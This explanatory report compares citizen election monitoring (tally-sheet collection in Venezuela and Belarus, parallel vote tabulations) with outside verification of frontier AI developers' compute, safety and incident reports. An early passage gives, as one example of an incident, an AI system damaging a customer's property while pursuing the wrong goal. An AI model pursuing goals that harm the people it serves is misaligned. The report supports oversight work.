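# Citizen election monitoring as a model for independent verification of AI developers

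## What do election monitors check, and what would a verifier of AI developers check?

In citizen election monitoring, a country's own people observe its elections. Trained, nonpartisan volunteers, known as citizen observers, watch the voting and counting, and the organisation that sent them publishes their findings. Millions of people in more than 90 countries have taken part, according to the *Declaration of Global Principles*, the charter that member groups of the Global Network of Domestic Election Monitors (GNDEM) must endorse.

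Much of election monitors' work is comparing numbers. Observers copy local results and compare them with the national result announced by the election authority. This kind of independent tally, usually based on a random sample of polling stations, is called a parallel vote tabulation (PVT) or quick count. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that trains observer groups, says in *Parallel Vote Tabulations* that it has supported over 180 PVTs since 1988. A PVT usually confirms the official result.

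The companies that build the most capable AI systems report their own computing use, how safe their systems are, and what has gone wrong. Outsiders who doubt these reports have little to check them against. Election monitors have dealt with this problem for decades, sometimes under governments that wanted them to fail, so some of their methods might also work for checking AI companies.

### From the ballot to the announced result

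An imaginary polling station receives 600 blank ballots. During the day, 412 people sign the voter list, and each puts one ballot in the box. When voting ends, the officials seal the slot, set aside the 188 unused ballots, open the box and check that it holds 412 ballots. Then they sort and count them: 230 for candidate A, 175 for candidate B and 7 invalid. They write these figures on a tally sheet, the signed record of the station's count. The sheet also has the station's name and code, the presiding officer's signature and usually the signatures of the party agents, who watch on behalf of candidates or parties.

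Most countries count votes at the polling station, partly for historical reasons. *Cybersecurity of Election Results Management Systems* (McDermott, Prochko and Chaudhary, 2022) describes how governments could rig the result when police or soldiers took the ballot boxes to a remote counting centre. Local counting prevented this, and cheats turned to altering the paper results form on its way to the district office. Election officials responded by using tamper-evident bags, giving copies of the form to agents and observers, and posting a copy on the wall outside the station.

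Each polling station sends its figures, on paper or electronically, to a centre where officials add them to the figures from other stations, a process called tabulation. Large countries tabulate in several layers (India has five), and the national authority at the top announces the total.

People can cheat at every one of these steps, and different methods leave different traces. The *Election Observation Handbook* of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental body that sends observers to its member states, lists many of these among its warning signs. If someone stuffs 50 extra ballots for A into the box, it will hold 462 ballots against 412 signatures on the voter list. The mismatch reveals the fraud unless the culprit also forges 50 signatures, so observers look for runs of similar handwriting on the list.

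Cheating during the count is harder to catch afterwards. Officials can reject B's ballots on a pretext or read some of them out as A's. If they move 40 votes this way, the sheet shows 270 for A, 135 for B and 7 invalid, which still adds up to 412, so checking the arithmetic won't expose the fraud. A witness has to stand close enough to see the marks on the ballots, which is why the OSCE treats keeping observers at a distance as a problem in its own right.

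After officials sign the results sheet, someone can alter or replace it on the way to the tabulation centre. A copy made at the station exposes the change. A clerk at the centre can also enter a different figure, which anyone with a copy can detect if the authority publishes results station by station. If it publishes only a district total, an outsider would need copies from every station in the district to prove the total wrong. The ACE Project, an online reference library on running elections, treats station-level publication as international best practice because it lets outsiders follow one station's figures through every stage of the count. The authority can also announce a national total without publishing any station figures to support it, as Venezuela's did in 2024.

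In the OSCE's experience, fraud is more likely during the count or the tabulation than during the voting. Its missions nevertheless collect most of their data on the voting, so their statistics are weakest for the stages where fraud is most likely. A two-person team can visit about ten polling stations in a day but stays at only one for the count, so it may hand in ten forms on the voting and one on the counting.

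An irregularity does not by itself prove fraud. In 2018 Pakistan's election authority asked presiding officers at more than 130,000 polling stations to photograph their tally sheets and send in the results by smartphone, with no time for a proper trial beforehand. The system faltered on election night, and the authority abandoned it at midnight. Accusations of manipulation followed. McDermott and colleagues report that no evidence of a cyberattack has emerged, and most informed commentators blame the failure on bad planning and too little testing.

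### Who may watch, and what they may see

Party agents want their side to win, so they are alert to cheating against their own candidate but much less useful when the cheating helps that candidate. The protection comes from having agents of rival parties in the same room. The law often entitles agents to a copy of the tally sheet. Under the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), which the ACE Project hosts, they should be able to follow every process, including the transport of the ballots.

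Citizen observers do not represent a candidate. GNDEM's members must stay independent of the government and the parties, and must refuse money that would create a conflict of interest. In most places they need accreditation from the election authority before they can enter a polling station. GNDEM holds that they should get at least as much access as party agents, journalists or foreign observers, and should receive the results recorded at each station. In France and Spain anyone may watch the count, according to the *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe*. In some other countries citizen observers have no legal right to attend the count, and an OSCE handbook for domestic groups suggests that they copy the results sheet posted outside or ask the party agents for their copies.

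International missions come from intergovernmental bodies or foreign organisations and usually need an invitation, as Stevens (2023) explains in *Key Issues and Risks Throughout the Electoral Cycle*. Under the 2005 declaration, they go only if they will have unimpeded access to all stages of the election and freedom to publish without interference. The missions assess the process. Those from the OSCE never certify a result, and their observers may not sign a tally sheet even where the law would let them. The weak point of these missions is that a government can refuse to invite them. The United States turned the OSCE away from its 2026 midterms, the first such refusal at a US federal election in over two decades, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Blocks International Board From Conducting Oversight of Midterm Elections*.

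### Four degrees of non-cooperation

"Uncooperative" covers a wide range of behaviour, and what observers can still do depends on how far the authority goes.

The mildest form of obstruction is delay, where an authority registers observers too late for them to rehearse. This particularly hurts a parallel vote tabulation (PVT), because observers have to reach specific polling stations and report accurately the same night. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025) calls a full-scale simulation in the weeks before the vote a must, and warns that governments may obstruct it by registering observers late.

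An election authority can admit observers but still withhold records, by refusing to give them copies of the tally sheets or by publishing totals without the figures for each polling station. Pressure sometimes persuades an authority to provide the records. Pakistan's authority did not put the scanned forms on its website after the 2013 election, but when civil society groups objected, it told its officers to make certified copies available.

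Even observers who are barred from polling stations can check a count if copies of the results are available outside the authority's control. Serbian authorities kept CeSID, a citizen group, from observing elections between 1997 and 2000. For the federal election of September 2000, its volunteers stood outside polling stations and collected results from party agents and posted sheets. Police had raided CeSID's headquarters and regional offices in the preceding weeks, so it prepared discreetly and handed out final instructions only shortly before the vote. By 4:30 the next morning it had released results from just over 1,096 stations, which indicated that the challenger, Vojislav Kostunica, had won outright. The public rejected the official result, which would have required a second round, and the authority then issued a new one with Kostunica as the winner.

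The most hostile authorities punish observers. During Russia's parliamentary election of September 2026, police at a St. Petersburg polling station used force on an observer for the opposition party Yabloko, and he lost consciousness, according to the party's account in ABC News' *Russian election observer loses consciousness during arrest, opposition party says* (2026). Yabloko said he then faced a charge of disobeying police orders. A new code of ethics also banned observers from making statements that could be construed as undermining confidence in the electoral system, which covers almost any adverse finding.

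Russia's election authority had registered more than 380,000 observers, 97,040 of them linked to the ruling party, United Russia. Yabloko and the Communist Party said that officials had turned away many of their observers. A large number of observers is therefore poor evidence of scrutiny unless we also know who sent them.

### What AI developers report about themselves

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of these companies and counts general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Much of the vocabulary used here comes from that paper. A verifier here is any outside party that checks a developer's statements, whether a public body, a hired auditor or a volunteer.

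An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. In a training run, thousands of chips gradually adjust those numbers over weeks or months to make the model better at predicting text or completing tasks. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the operations they perform. A developer may report how many operations a run took, and outsiders care because the figure is a rough guide to how capable the model could be.

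Safety claims are statements about how a model behaves, what safeguards surround it or which tests it has passed. Most of these tests are evaluations, in which an evaluator gives the model tasks or questions, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and scores its responses. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of a model or the company behind it. They reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, giving a training compute figure as an example.

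Incidents are things that have gone wrong, such as a thief copying the model, a criminal using it to break into a network, or the system damaging a customer's property while pursuing the wrong goal. The developer first decides whether to report an incident at all. An unreported incident leaves nothing for anyone to dispute, unlike a false compute figure.

All three reports may concern an internal model, which the developer uses but has not released. A company might keep a system in-house because it is dangerous, or offer a version with fewer restrictions to selected customers. A verifier who tests only the public product learns little about either system.

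Election authorities and AI developers both hold most of the evidence needed to examine them, and both gain from a favourable finding. An election authority keeps the ballots, the original sheets and the servers, and McDermott and colleagues note that manipulation is easier to carry out and harder to detect where incumbents directly control the authority. An AI developer competes on capability and speed while also judging whether its own system is too risky to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Most outside assessors see only public material, so they can rarely tell exactly how a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

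Outside testing helps where developers allow it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But these developers agreed to be tested, so their cases are little guide to how testing would work with a developer that has something to hide. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the top grade, an auditor could rule out serious deception, but they judge that this is not yet feasible.

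### Three places where the analogy may break

**A true total.** The box in the imaginary polling station held 230 votes for A. People may argue over a few badly marked papers, but there is a correct total, and an honest recount would come close to it. Compute looks similar, since a training run uses a definite number of operations, although someone must still decide whether to count failed runs and side experiments. The number of incidents depends on what qualifies as one. Safety has no total, since a model may pass every test that anyone thought to run and still be unsafe. Developers also keep changing their systems, so Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

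Election observers can usually point to a law, an accreditation rule or an international commitment that gives them a right to observe. AI developers that share non-public information typically do so under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Recent audit laws and pledges may change this. The contrast is sharpest over secrecy. Under the 2005 declaration, a host country must not make international missions sign nondisclosure agreements about its election technology. Brundage and colleagues recommend such agreements for the most sensitive material, which is reasonable because tally sheets are meant for publication, while a stolen model or a detailed account of how to defeat its safeguards could do real harm.

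An election produces thousands of similar local counts. Pakistan's 130,000 polling stations all followed the same procedure on the same day, so monitors can check a sample to judge the rest. A large fraud also needs many accomplices, many of them working in front of a rival's agent. A frontier AI developer may have only a few training runs that matter, and it carries them out in-house with no competitor present. A verifier could in principle sample things the developer has in large numbers, such as chips, log entries and conversations with users, but the developer draws up the list to sample from. A log entry missing from that list may leave no trace, unlike a polling station missing from the official list, which still has voters queuing outside.

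## How can outsiders prove a result that the authority will not document?

Shortly after midnight on 29 July 2024, Venezuela's election authority declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won the previous day's election. It gave him 51.2% of the vote and his main challenger, Edmundo González, 44.2%, with 80% of the tally sheets counted. It published no figures for any polling station. Within a day, the opposition was using printouts from the authority's own voting machines to show that González had won by about two to one.

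The Carter Center, an American organisation, has followed Venezuelan elections since 1998. Its report, *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela*, describes an agreement it signed with the authority in May 2024 that guaranteed its mission free observation and free speech. The authority withdrew its invitation to the European Union the same month, which left the Center's 17 experts and observers as the only independent long-term mission from abroad. They watched the close of voting at seven polling stations, so for the rest of the country they needed the authority's detailed results. On election night the authority withheld them, contrary to the agreement. The Center publicly asked for the figures on 29 July. On 30 July it withdrew its mission, citing the security situation and the authority's refusal, and said that the election could not be considered democratic.

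The authority blamed a cyberattack, but it had earlier said that the network carrying the results had no connection to the internet. It later said that the attack had hit its website, but the Carter Center points out that it could have given the parties the results on a flash drive. It also cancelled all three post-election audits, including one that would have examined the transmission lines.

The claim that Maduro's lead was "irreversible" on election night conflicts with the authority's own numbers. The authority put him 704,114 votes ahead that night, but its second bulletin, on 2 August, implied that about 2.3 million votes had not yet been counted when it announced that lead.

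### What each machine leaves behind

Venezuela had 30,026 polling stations in 2024, each with one voting machine. The voter picks a candidate on a touchscreen, and the machine records the vote and prints a paper receipt. The voter checks the receipt and drops it into a box. After voting ends, the poll workers and party agents sign on the screen, and the machine prints the tally sheet, or acta, on a long strip of paper. It then sends the results to Caracas.

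The QR code at the bottom of the sheet contains the station's results as text, so nobody has to retype them. The sheet also has a hash at the top, a number that a fixed procedure calculates from an electronic file, in this case the machine's record of the votes. Even a slight change to the file produces a different number. Outsiders can't check the hash at first, because they need the machine's file to recalculate it and the authority keeps the machines. But if the authority ever released altered files, outsiders could detect the changes by comparing the files' hashes with the printed ones.

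Poll workers then open some of the boxes and count the receipts by hand, in public. The 2024 manual required them to open one box in a voting centre with up to four machines, two in a centre with five to eight, three in a centre with nine to eleven, and four in larger centres. That comes to 55.4% of all boxes. The workers choose the boxes on the spot, usually by drawing slips of paper from a hat.

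By law the authority must also publish the result from each machine. Anyone with a tally sheet can then compare it with the hand count and the published result. *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (Kronick, 2024) describes how this has worked in earlier disputes. When the opposition contested Maduro's narrow win in 2013, the authority extended the hand count to every box, and the receipts matched the machine totals apart from a minuscule number of missing slips. In the state of Bolívar in 2017, the figures on the authority's website did not match the sheets that opposition agents had kept, which exposed a fraud.

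Kronick also explains why Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, introduced such a system while he was concentrating power. Chávez was winning elections when the machines arrived in 2004, and he needed a way to defend real results against false accusations. Maduro inherited the paper trail after the government had lost its electoral support.

### Getting the sheets out

Citizen observers could not have collected the tally sheets. The authority allowed only 600 observers for 15,797 voting centres, and they needed its approval before publishing a report. Party agents had a legal right to a copy of the sheet, and the González campaign based its plan on that right.

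According to ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets*, the opposition campaign had 90,000 party agents. In workshops in the months before the election, volunteers learned that the law let them stay beside the voting machines from before the polls opened until the results had been sent to Caracas. The campaign told agents to get their tally sheet before the machine transmitted the results, scan the QR code with a custom-made app, and take the paper to a place with a suitable scanner. If an agent felt unsafe or had no transport, another volunteer collected the sheet and carried it by car, motorcycle, bicycle or boat.

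Officials had made this difficult well before election day. A new rule required agents to be registered voters at the polling station where they served, which made it harder for the opposition to cover the 1,762 new voting centres. Most of these were in ruling-party strongholds, according to election experts and the opposition. The authority's online system for registering agents kept failing. On election day, officials turned some agents away and refused to give others their copies. Many agents insisted on their rights, manual in hand, and some stayed until after 11 p.m. By the time the authority's president appeared on television handing Maduro his certificate of victory, the campaign had scanned more than half of the sheets.

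Once people outside an authority's control have copied a record at the source, the authority cannot recall it and can only say that the copies are false. Early on 2 August, masked attackers broke into the opposition's headquarters and took documents and equipment, but voters had already been looking up scans of their own stations' sheets online, and the campaign released the whole set that day. The timing also helped, because an agent who took the sheet before transmission had it before anyone in Caracas knew the national result. Outsiders rarely get an AI developer's training logs that early.

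### The worst case for González

The campaign published sheets from 81.7% of polling stations, but the opposition found it easier to get sheets where it was strong. According to Kronick, in the 2015 legislative election it had won 55% of the vote at the stations whose sheets it later obtained and 48% at the others. The missing sheets could therefore have been much better for Maduro.

The Carter Center dealt with this by calculating the worst case, in which every registered voter at the 5,494 polling stations without a published sheet turned out and voted for Maduro. Those stations had 3,576,544 registered voters, according to a station-by-station list that the authority had given the parties before the election.

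| | Published sheets | Missing stations, worst case | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| González | 7,156,462 | 0 | 7,156,462 | 50.27% |
| Maduro | 3,241,461 | 3,576,544 | 6,818,005 | 47.89% |
| Other candidates | 261,205 | 0 | 261,205 | 1.83% |
| All valid votes | 10,659,128 | 3,576,544 | 14,235,672 | |

González still wins by 338,457 votes, and the Center puts his share at 50.2%. The official register had about 71,000 more names than the two groups of stations combined. Most of these were probably Venezuelans abroad, and their votes could not have closed the gap either. Real turnout was about 60%, so the true margin was far larger.

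Outsiders can prove who won from an incomplete set of tally sheets if the leader's margin on the available sheets is larger than the number of registered voters at the missing stations. The proof requires genuine sheets and an accurate list of stations, but no assumption about how the missing stations voted. In this case, the authority had handed over the list before it had a result to protect.

*Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by the Colombian citizen observer group MOE Colombia, reached the same conclusion with fewer sheets. The group's software could not read some of the published images, so it had only 73.1% of the election's tally sheets, too few for the Carter Center's method. Instead, it took the authority's count of all votes cast, 12,335,883, which no party had disputed, and subtracted the 9,515,322 votes on the sheets it had read. That left about 2.82 million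 votes. González was 3.5 million ahead, so he would still have led even if every one of them had gone to an opponent. The report prints a slightly higher remainder than its totals imply and puts his minimum lead at 629,420; the totals give about 680,000. The method leaves out the 3% of sheets that the authority had not yet counted.

The official figures also contradict the sheets. The authority's second bulletin credited González with 5,326,104 votes from 96.87% of the tally sheets. The published sheets gave him 1.8 million more votes from fewer stations. A candidate's total cannot fall as more sheets come in, so either the bulletin or a large number of the sheets had to be false.

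### A separate count from a sample

The worst-case calculation identifies the winner but gives little information about the margin. AltaVista, a parallel vote tabulation run by Venezuelan civil society, estimated the margin from a sample its organisers had chosen before the vote. Figueiredo, Gomez Duarte and colleagues (2024) set out the method on election day in *Estimating Vote Counts with Limited Electoral Integrity*. They ranked voting centres by their support for the government in earlier elections, divided them into seven groups with about equal numbers of voters, and drew 1,500 polling stations from across the seven groups. One of the four authors used a pseudonym for safety.

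AltaVista estimated that González won 66.12% of the vote and Maduro 31.39%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The campaign's sheets gave 67.1% and 30.4%. González's share was about one point higher in the campaign's count, as would be expected if the campaign had collected more sheets in friendly areas. Kronick used past voting to estimate the results at the stations without sheets, and put González's national share at about 66%, almost the same as AltaVista's figure. Even in the group of centres most loyal to the government, AltaVista found a near tie, with 48.71% for Maduro and 48.37% for González.

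AltaVista did not get results from its whole sample. Its results page lists verified submissions from 997 voting centres, and its estimate assumes that the missing stations in each group had similar results to the others. The half-point margin of error doesn't cover errors in that assumption, though they would have to be enormous to put Maduro ahead. AltaVista also used photographs of the same machine printouts as the campaign, so it could not have detected machines that printed false totals. Its count is still good evidence that the campaign did not pick out favourable sheets.

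### Forged sheets or rigged machines?

The government called the sheets forgeries, and Maduro and his campaign manager, Jorge Rodríguez, argued that signatures were missing. Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024), in *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results*, reported that soldiers, militia, police and ruling-party loyalists had kept some opposition agents from entering and signing. Others claimed on social media that signatures were repeated. MOE Colombia checked at least 100 sheets by eye and found one case of similar-looking signatures, with different identity numbers beside them. It said only handwriting analysis could settle that case.

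Garcia Cano and colleagues at the Associated Press also decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 images. They counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro, but cautioned that they could not verify the sheets' authenticity. A QR code that matches the printed figures shows only that nobody altered one without the other, and someone who forged a whole sheet could make them match.

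Physical copies are better evidence than the photographs online. The Carter Center examined several physical copies and found that they were printed on the authority's security paper, with the signatures, hashes and digital signatures in place. The photographs varied in quality and metadata, as one would expect from thousands of different phones.

For me the missing rival sheets would be the hardest thing for the forgery theory to explain.

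Maduro's party had agents across the country with the same right to a copy, and the authority received its own copy from every station, but neither produced any. Kronick knew of one report of a rival sheet, which others quickly debunked. The campaign's figures match videos from election night that appear to show poll workers reading out results.

Genuine sheets could still carry false totals if the software printed a correct receipt for each voter but moved every fifth Maduro vote to González on the tally sheet. The hand count is meant to catch this, because the receipts in the box would no longer add up to the total on the sheet. Kronick argues that when the hand counts, the sheets and the published machine results all agree, they all but rule out fabrication. If the campaign's figures were false, the campaign must have hacked or recruited Ex-Cle, the company that the authority had chosen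 to supply the machines, and every pro-Maduro witness and official with a contradictory hand-count form must have kept quiet about it.

The argument is weaker for 2024 than for earlier elections. This time the campaign published the machine results, which it had copied from the sheets, so their agreement with the sheets shows only that the campaign copied them accurately. The authority holds most of the hand-count forms. At Kronick's request, campaign officials asked agents for photographs of these forms. They received several dozen, and all the legible ones matched. For the other forms, the argument relies on the government's silence, though it had every reason to publish a form that helped it.

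Poll workers may also have opened fewer boxes than the rules required. Eugenio Martínez, a journalist who covers Venezuelan elections, told Kronick that they probably opened closer to 30%. Even then, if someone had rigged 20 machines and workers opened a random 30% of boxes, the chance of missing all 20 would be less than one in a thousand.

### Why poll workers now choose the boxes

The hand count is a good test only if nobody can predict which boxes the workers will open. Venezuelans learned this from the first vote on the new machines, an August 2004 referendum on whether to remove Chávez. Officially, 59% voted to keep him, but two exit polls had shown him losing heavily, and his opponents suspected the machines.

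Every voter had received a paper receipt, so a good audit could have settled the matter. But the authority centrally selected only 1% of the boxes to audit. Kronick, citing work by Hausmann and Rigobon, reports that the sample was not random. An authority that knows which boxes will be opened can leave the machines for those boxes alone and rig the other 99%.

International observers obtained another hand count three days after the vote. The receipts matched the machine totals, and the sampled stations had voted like the rest of the country in the past. But the boxes had been in storage for those three days, and the records of who had handled them were too weak to rule out tampering.

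The doubts lasted for years. In 2011, Delfino and Salas pointed out that at stations with machines, the correlation between votes against Chávez and signatures on the petition for the referendum was 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight line). At stations with paper ballots, it was 0.6. This raised the possibility that the machines were calculating the votes from the signatures. Kronick found a more ordinary explanation. The paper-ballot stations were much smaller and included embassies, where people had had less chance to sign. Among small stations inside Venezuela, the correlations for the two kinds of station were almost the same, at 0.933 and 0.932.

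The authority later raised the share of boxes counted by hand to about half and let poll workers draw them at the polling station. Anyone planning to rig the machines then had to expect that any machine's results could be checked by hand.

### Belarus: too few sheets to name a winner

Outsiders had much less evidence to work with after the Belarusian presidential election of August 2020. The election authority announced that Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, had won about 80% of the vote and his main challenger, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, about 10%. Officials had kept most independent observers out of the polling stations. Golos, a volunteer online platform, gathered photographs of tally sheets from about 1,300 of nearly 5,800 stations.

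With less than a quarter of the sheets, the worst-case method cannot identify a winner, because the missing stations have more than enough voters to overturn any lead. The sheets could still discredit the official total. They recorded about 470,000 votes for Tsikhanouskaya, while the authority reported fewer than 590,000 for her in the whole country. If both figures were right, she averaged fewer than 30 votes at the remaining stations, compared with about 360 at those with a sheet. Larger, urban stations may have been overrepresented among the photographs, but that could hardly explain a more than tenfold difference.

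Belarus also had no machine printouts. Officials counted paper ballots by hand, largely unwatched, so they could write a false result on the sheet, and an accurate copy would repeat it. Golos therefore also asked voters to photograph their marked ballots. At some stations, it received more photographs of ballots marked for Tsikhanouskaya than there were votes recorded for her on the sheet, which means the sheet was false if the photographs were genuine.

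### After the proof

Maduro asked Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal to review the result, and on 22 August 2024 it confirmed his victory. The Carter Center notes that the court published no method or evidence and excluded opposition agents from the examination. González left for Spain in September after learning that he might be arrested, and Maduro began a new term on 10 January 2025.

US troops captured Maduro in January 2026 and took him to New York to face criminal charges, as Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026) reports. González did not take office then either. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and in October 2026 she promised elections under a reformed authority.

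The court that upheld the 2024 result is also being replaced, and Singer (2026) reported in *A new Supreme Tribunal for Venezuela, rushed and without clear rules* that civil society groups were demanding more openness about the choice of judges. Otero (2026) reported in *Rubio dice que en diciembre estarán las instituciones básicas para las elecciones* that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, expects the election in the third quarter of 2027. Venezuela had still not set a date as of 20 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Capriles Backs Machado, Faults Assembly* (2026).

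## How can a sample of polling stations test a national result?

Venezuela's opposition needed 90,000 party agents to collect about four-fifths of the country's tally sheets. A parallel vote tabulation (PVT) takes far fewer people, because it estimates the national result from a random sample of polling stations, often 500 to 1,500. If the official result lies well outside the estimate's margin of error, the figures probably changed somewhere between the polling stations and the announcement.

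### From a full tally to a sample

In the first attempt, before the Philippine presidential election of 1986, a citizen group called NAMFREL recruited 500,000 people to collect the results from every polling station in the country rather than a sample. According to *Process and Results Verification for Transparency* (Brothers, Brown and colleagues, 2023), NDI's current manual for observers, the election authority declared that President Ferdinand Marcos had won with 53.6% of the vote, but NAMFREL's tally put his challenger, Corazon Aquino, ahead. Exposing this discrepancy helped to end Marcos's rule.

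The ACE Project puts NAMFREL's coverage at 70% of polling stations. Even with such a large effort, voters at the missing stations might have voted differently from the rest, as in Venezuela.

Two years later Chileans voted on whether General Augusto Pinochet should remain president. The Committee for Free Elections, a citizen group, could not cover all 22,000 polling stations, so it drew a statistical sample and correctly forecast that "No" would win. The junta conceded. Estok, Nevitte and Cowan, in *The Quick Count and Election Observation*, note that NDI helped to develop the Chilean count. NDI believes the count deterred fraud, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it has trained many of the groups whose successes it describes. The accuracy of the forecast is easier to check than the count's effect on fraud.

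### Running a PVT

Organisers draw the sample from a full list of polling stations, called the sampling frame, which the election authority normally provides. They need the list well before election day because they recruit and train observers for particular stations.

Organisers then draw the sample at random. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* uses figures from Peru's 2001 presidential election to describe a draw that needs no computer. The organisers wanted 1,020 of 90,780 polling stations, or one in every 89. Someone puts 89 numbered slips in a hat and pulls out, say, number 54. The sample is then the 54th station on a shuffled list, the 143rd, and every 89th after that. After the draw, organisers must not replace a remote station with one beside a main road, because the sample would then over-represent places that are easy to reach.

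Each observer stays at one station from before it opens until officials announce the count. The observer uses a form to record the official figures and details of how the vote was conducted, such as whether officials counted the ballots properly and whether the party agents accepted the result. Observers do not count ballots themselves, and unlike exit pollsters, they never ask people how they voted.

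Observers usually send their answers by coded text message. A citizen group in Montenegro pioneered this in the 2006 independence referendum, when 200 observers texted their reports straight into a database. Staff at a data centre look for errors, such as more votes than ballots, and check them with the observer.

The analysts examine how the vote was conducted before they estimate a result. If officials stuffed ballot boxes at many of the sample stations, an estimate would only reproduce the fraud. In 2013 the Zimbabwe Electoral Support Network judged the run-up to the election so unfair that no count could reflect what voters wanted. It still sent observers to a sample of stations, but it published only their findings on the voting, which included widespread disenfranchisement in the cities.

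The Westminster Foundation for Democracy advises groups to publish as soon as they have finished their checks and warns against running projections while reports are still coming in. Sometimes the result is too close to call, as the Montenegrin group found in its country's referendum. The group said so and asked people to wait for the official result.

Authorities have also tried to stop publication. According to the ACE Project, the authority in Bulgaria banned a citizen group from circulating its results in 1990 and relented only at the last minute. The opposition was certain it had won, and tension was rising at a large rally in the capital. Brothers and colleagues report that the group's count persuaded the demonstrators that their side had lost without being cheated, and they went home peacefully.

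### How many stations?

The Peruvian organisers first decided how much error they could accept. They chose a margin of 0.32 percentage points at 99% confidence, which means that if they repeated the draw many times, about 99 in 100 estimates would land within 0.32 points of the truth. NDI then gives this formula for the number of voters in the sample:

n = P(1 − P) / [E²/z² + P(1 − P)/N]

P is the expected share of the vote, and 0.5 is the most cautious choice. E is the margin of error (0.0032), N is the number of eligible voters (14,570,774), and z is a multiplier for the confidence level, 2.58 for 99%. NDI calculates a sample of 163,185 voters. (A z of 2.58 gives about 160,700, so NDI probably used a value near 2.60.) Peru had about 160 voters per polling station, so the sample comes to about 1,020 stations.

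The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the country. If Peru had ten times as many voters, the formula would give a sample of about 162,300 voters instead of 160,700. Early organisers often aimed for around 10% of the population, according to the ACE Project, but Brothers and colleagues advise against fixing a percentage. Observers covered about 270 of Montenegro's 1,250 stations in 2020, while about 1,500 were enough for Indonesia's half a million stations in 2004.

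The trouble with the Peruvian calculation is the division by 160.

### Neighbours vote alike

The formula gives the right margin for 163,185 voters picked one at a time from all over the country. A PVT picks 1,020 polling stations and includes every voter at each one. Neighbours tend to vote alike, so the 160th voter at a station adds much less information than a voter from somewhere new. If everyone at a station always voted the same way, the whole sample would be only as informative as 1,020 voters, one from each station.

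Most countries lie somewhere in between. Suppose that a candidate's share varies between stations with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that roughly two-thirds of stations are within 15 points of the average. The margin is then

2.58 × 0.15 / √1020 = 0.012, or 1.2 points.

The margin of error on each candidate's share is about 1.2 points, almost four times the 0.32 points that the organisers planned for. In a two-candidate race, the margin of error on the lead is twice as large, about 2.4 points, because a sample that overstates one candidate's share understates the other's by the same amount.

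Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the variance of the actual estimate divided by the variance from the same number of voters picked individually. If voters were scattered among stations at random, the standard deviation of a candidate's share across stations would be only about 4 points (0.5/√160 = 0.0395). With a standard deviation of 15 points, the design effect is (0.15/0.0395)², or 14.4. The 163,000 voters therefore give about as precise an estimate as 11,300 picked individually, and reaching the planned margin would take roughly 12,600 stations.

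NDI's chapter partly concedes this, putting the real margin somewhere between the figure for voters and the figure for stations. Counting each station as a single voter would give a margin of 4 points. Brothers and colleagues treat each station as a cluster, and explain that nobody can know the final margin until the results are in, because it depends on how much the results differ between stations. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy considers these differences more important than the size of the sample.

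Organisers can narrow the margin without recruiting more observers by stratifying the sample, which means dividing the stations into groups that vote differently and drawing from each group separately. For example, half the stations might be urban, where a candidate averages 62%, and half rural, where the candidate averages 38%. The standard deviation is 9 points within each half but 15 across the country, because each half's average is 12 points from the national average and 9² + 12² = 15². A simple random sample might include 540 urban stations and 480 rural ones, which would push the estimate up. Drawing 510 from each half prevents this imbalance, so only the 9-point variation within the halves remains, and the margin falls from 1.2 points to 0.7.

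Dividing polling stations into groups before sampling helps only if the groups vote differently. AltaVista's organisers grouped stations by past votes in Venezuela, while many others group them by province or by whether they are urban or rural.

### Missing reports

Groups running their first PVT typically receive about 75% of their reports within three hours, according to NDI, and the missing ones come disproportionately from remote areas. These missing reports can cause a larger error than clustering. Suppose 70% of stations are easy to reach and a candidate wins 55% of the vote there, while the remaining 30% are remote and the candidate wins 40%. The true result is 50.5%. If 90% of the easy-to-reach stations report but only 40% of the remote ones do, the group has 75% of its sample, and its estimate is 52.6%, which is 2.1 points too high. The margin of error doesn't account for this, since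 it measures only the random variation that comes from drawing a sample.

NDI's older advice was to draw extra stations, at least half of them in rural areas, and to add 20% if the group expected 80% of its reports to arrive. That is slightly too few, because 80% of 1,224 stations is 979, and the group would need to add 25% to end up with 1,020. Adding stations also doesn't address why some fail to report. Analysts can give reports from remote stations more weight, which would bring the estimate above back to 50.5%, but only if the remote stations that reported resemble those that did not. They may not if some reports are missing because a local party boss threw the observers out.

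Brothers and colleagues distrust weighting for this reason, and now expect reports from nearly every station in the sample. Between 2015 and 2021, groups in about 20 countries received reports from more than 98% of their sampled stations.

Organisers keep the list of sample stations secret until election day. An authority that knew the list could bar observers from stations it did not want watched. It could also rig only the sample stations, so that the estimate agreed with a false national total. In Peru that would have meant rigging about 1% of the stations. In Venezuela's 2004 audit, the risk was instead that only the boxes chosen for checking would be free of fraud.

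### Zambia, August 2026

The Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG), a coalition of Zambian faith organisations, had already run three PVTs of presidential elections. CCMG (2016) found its estimates consistent with the official result that year. In 2021 the group confirmed that the incumbent, Edgar Lungu, had lost to Hakainde Hichilema, and Lungu conceded.

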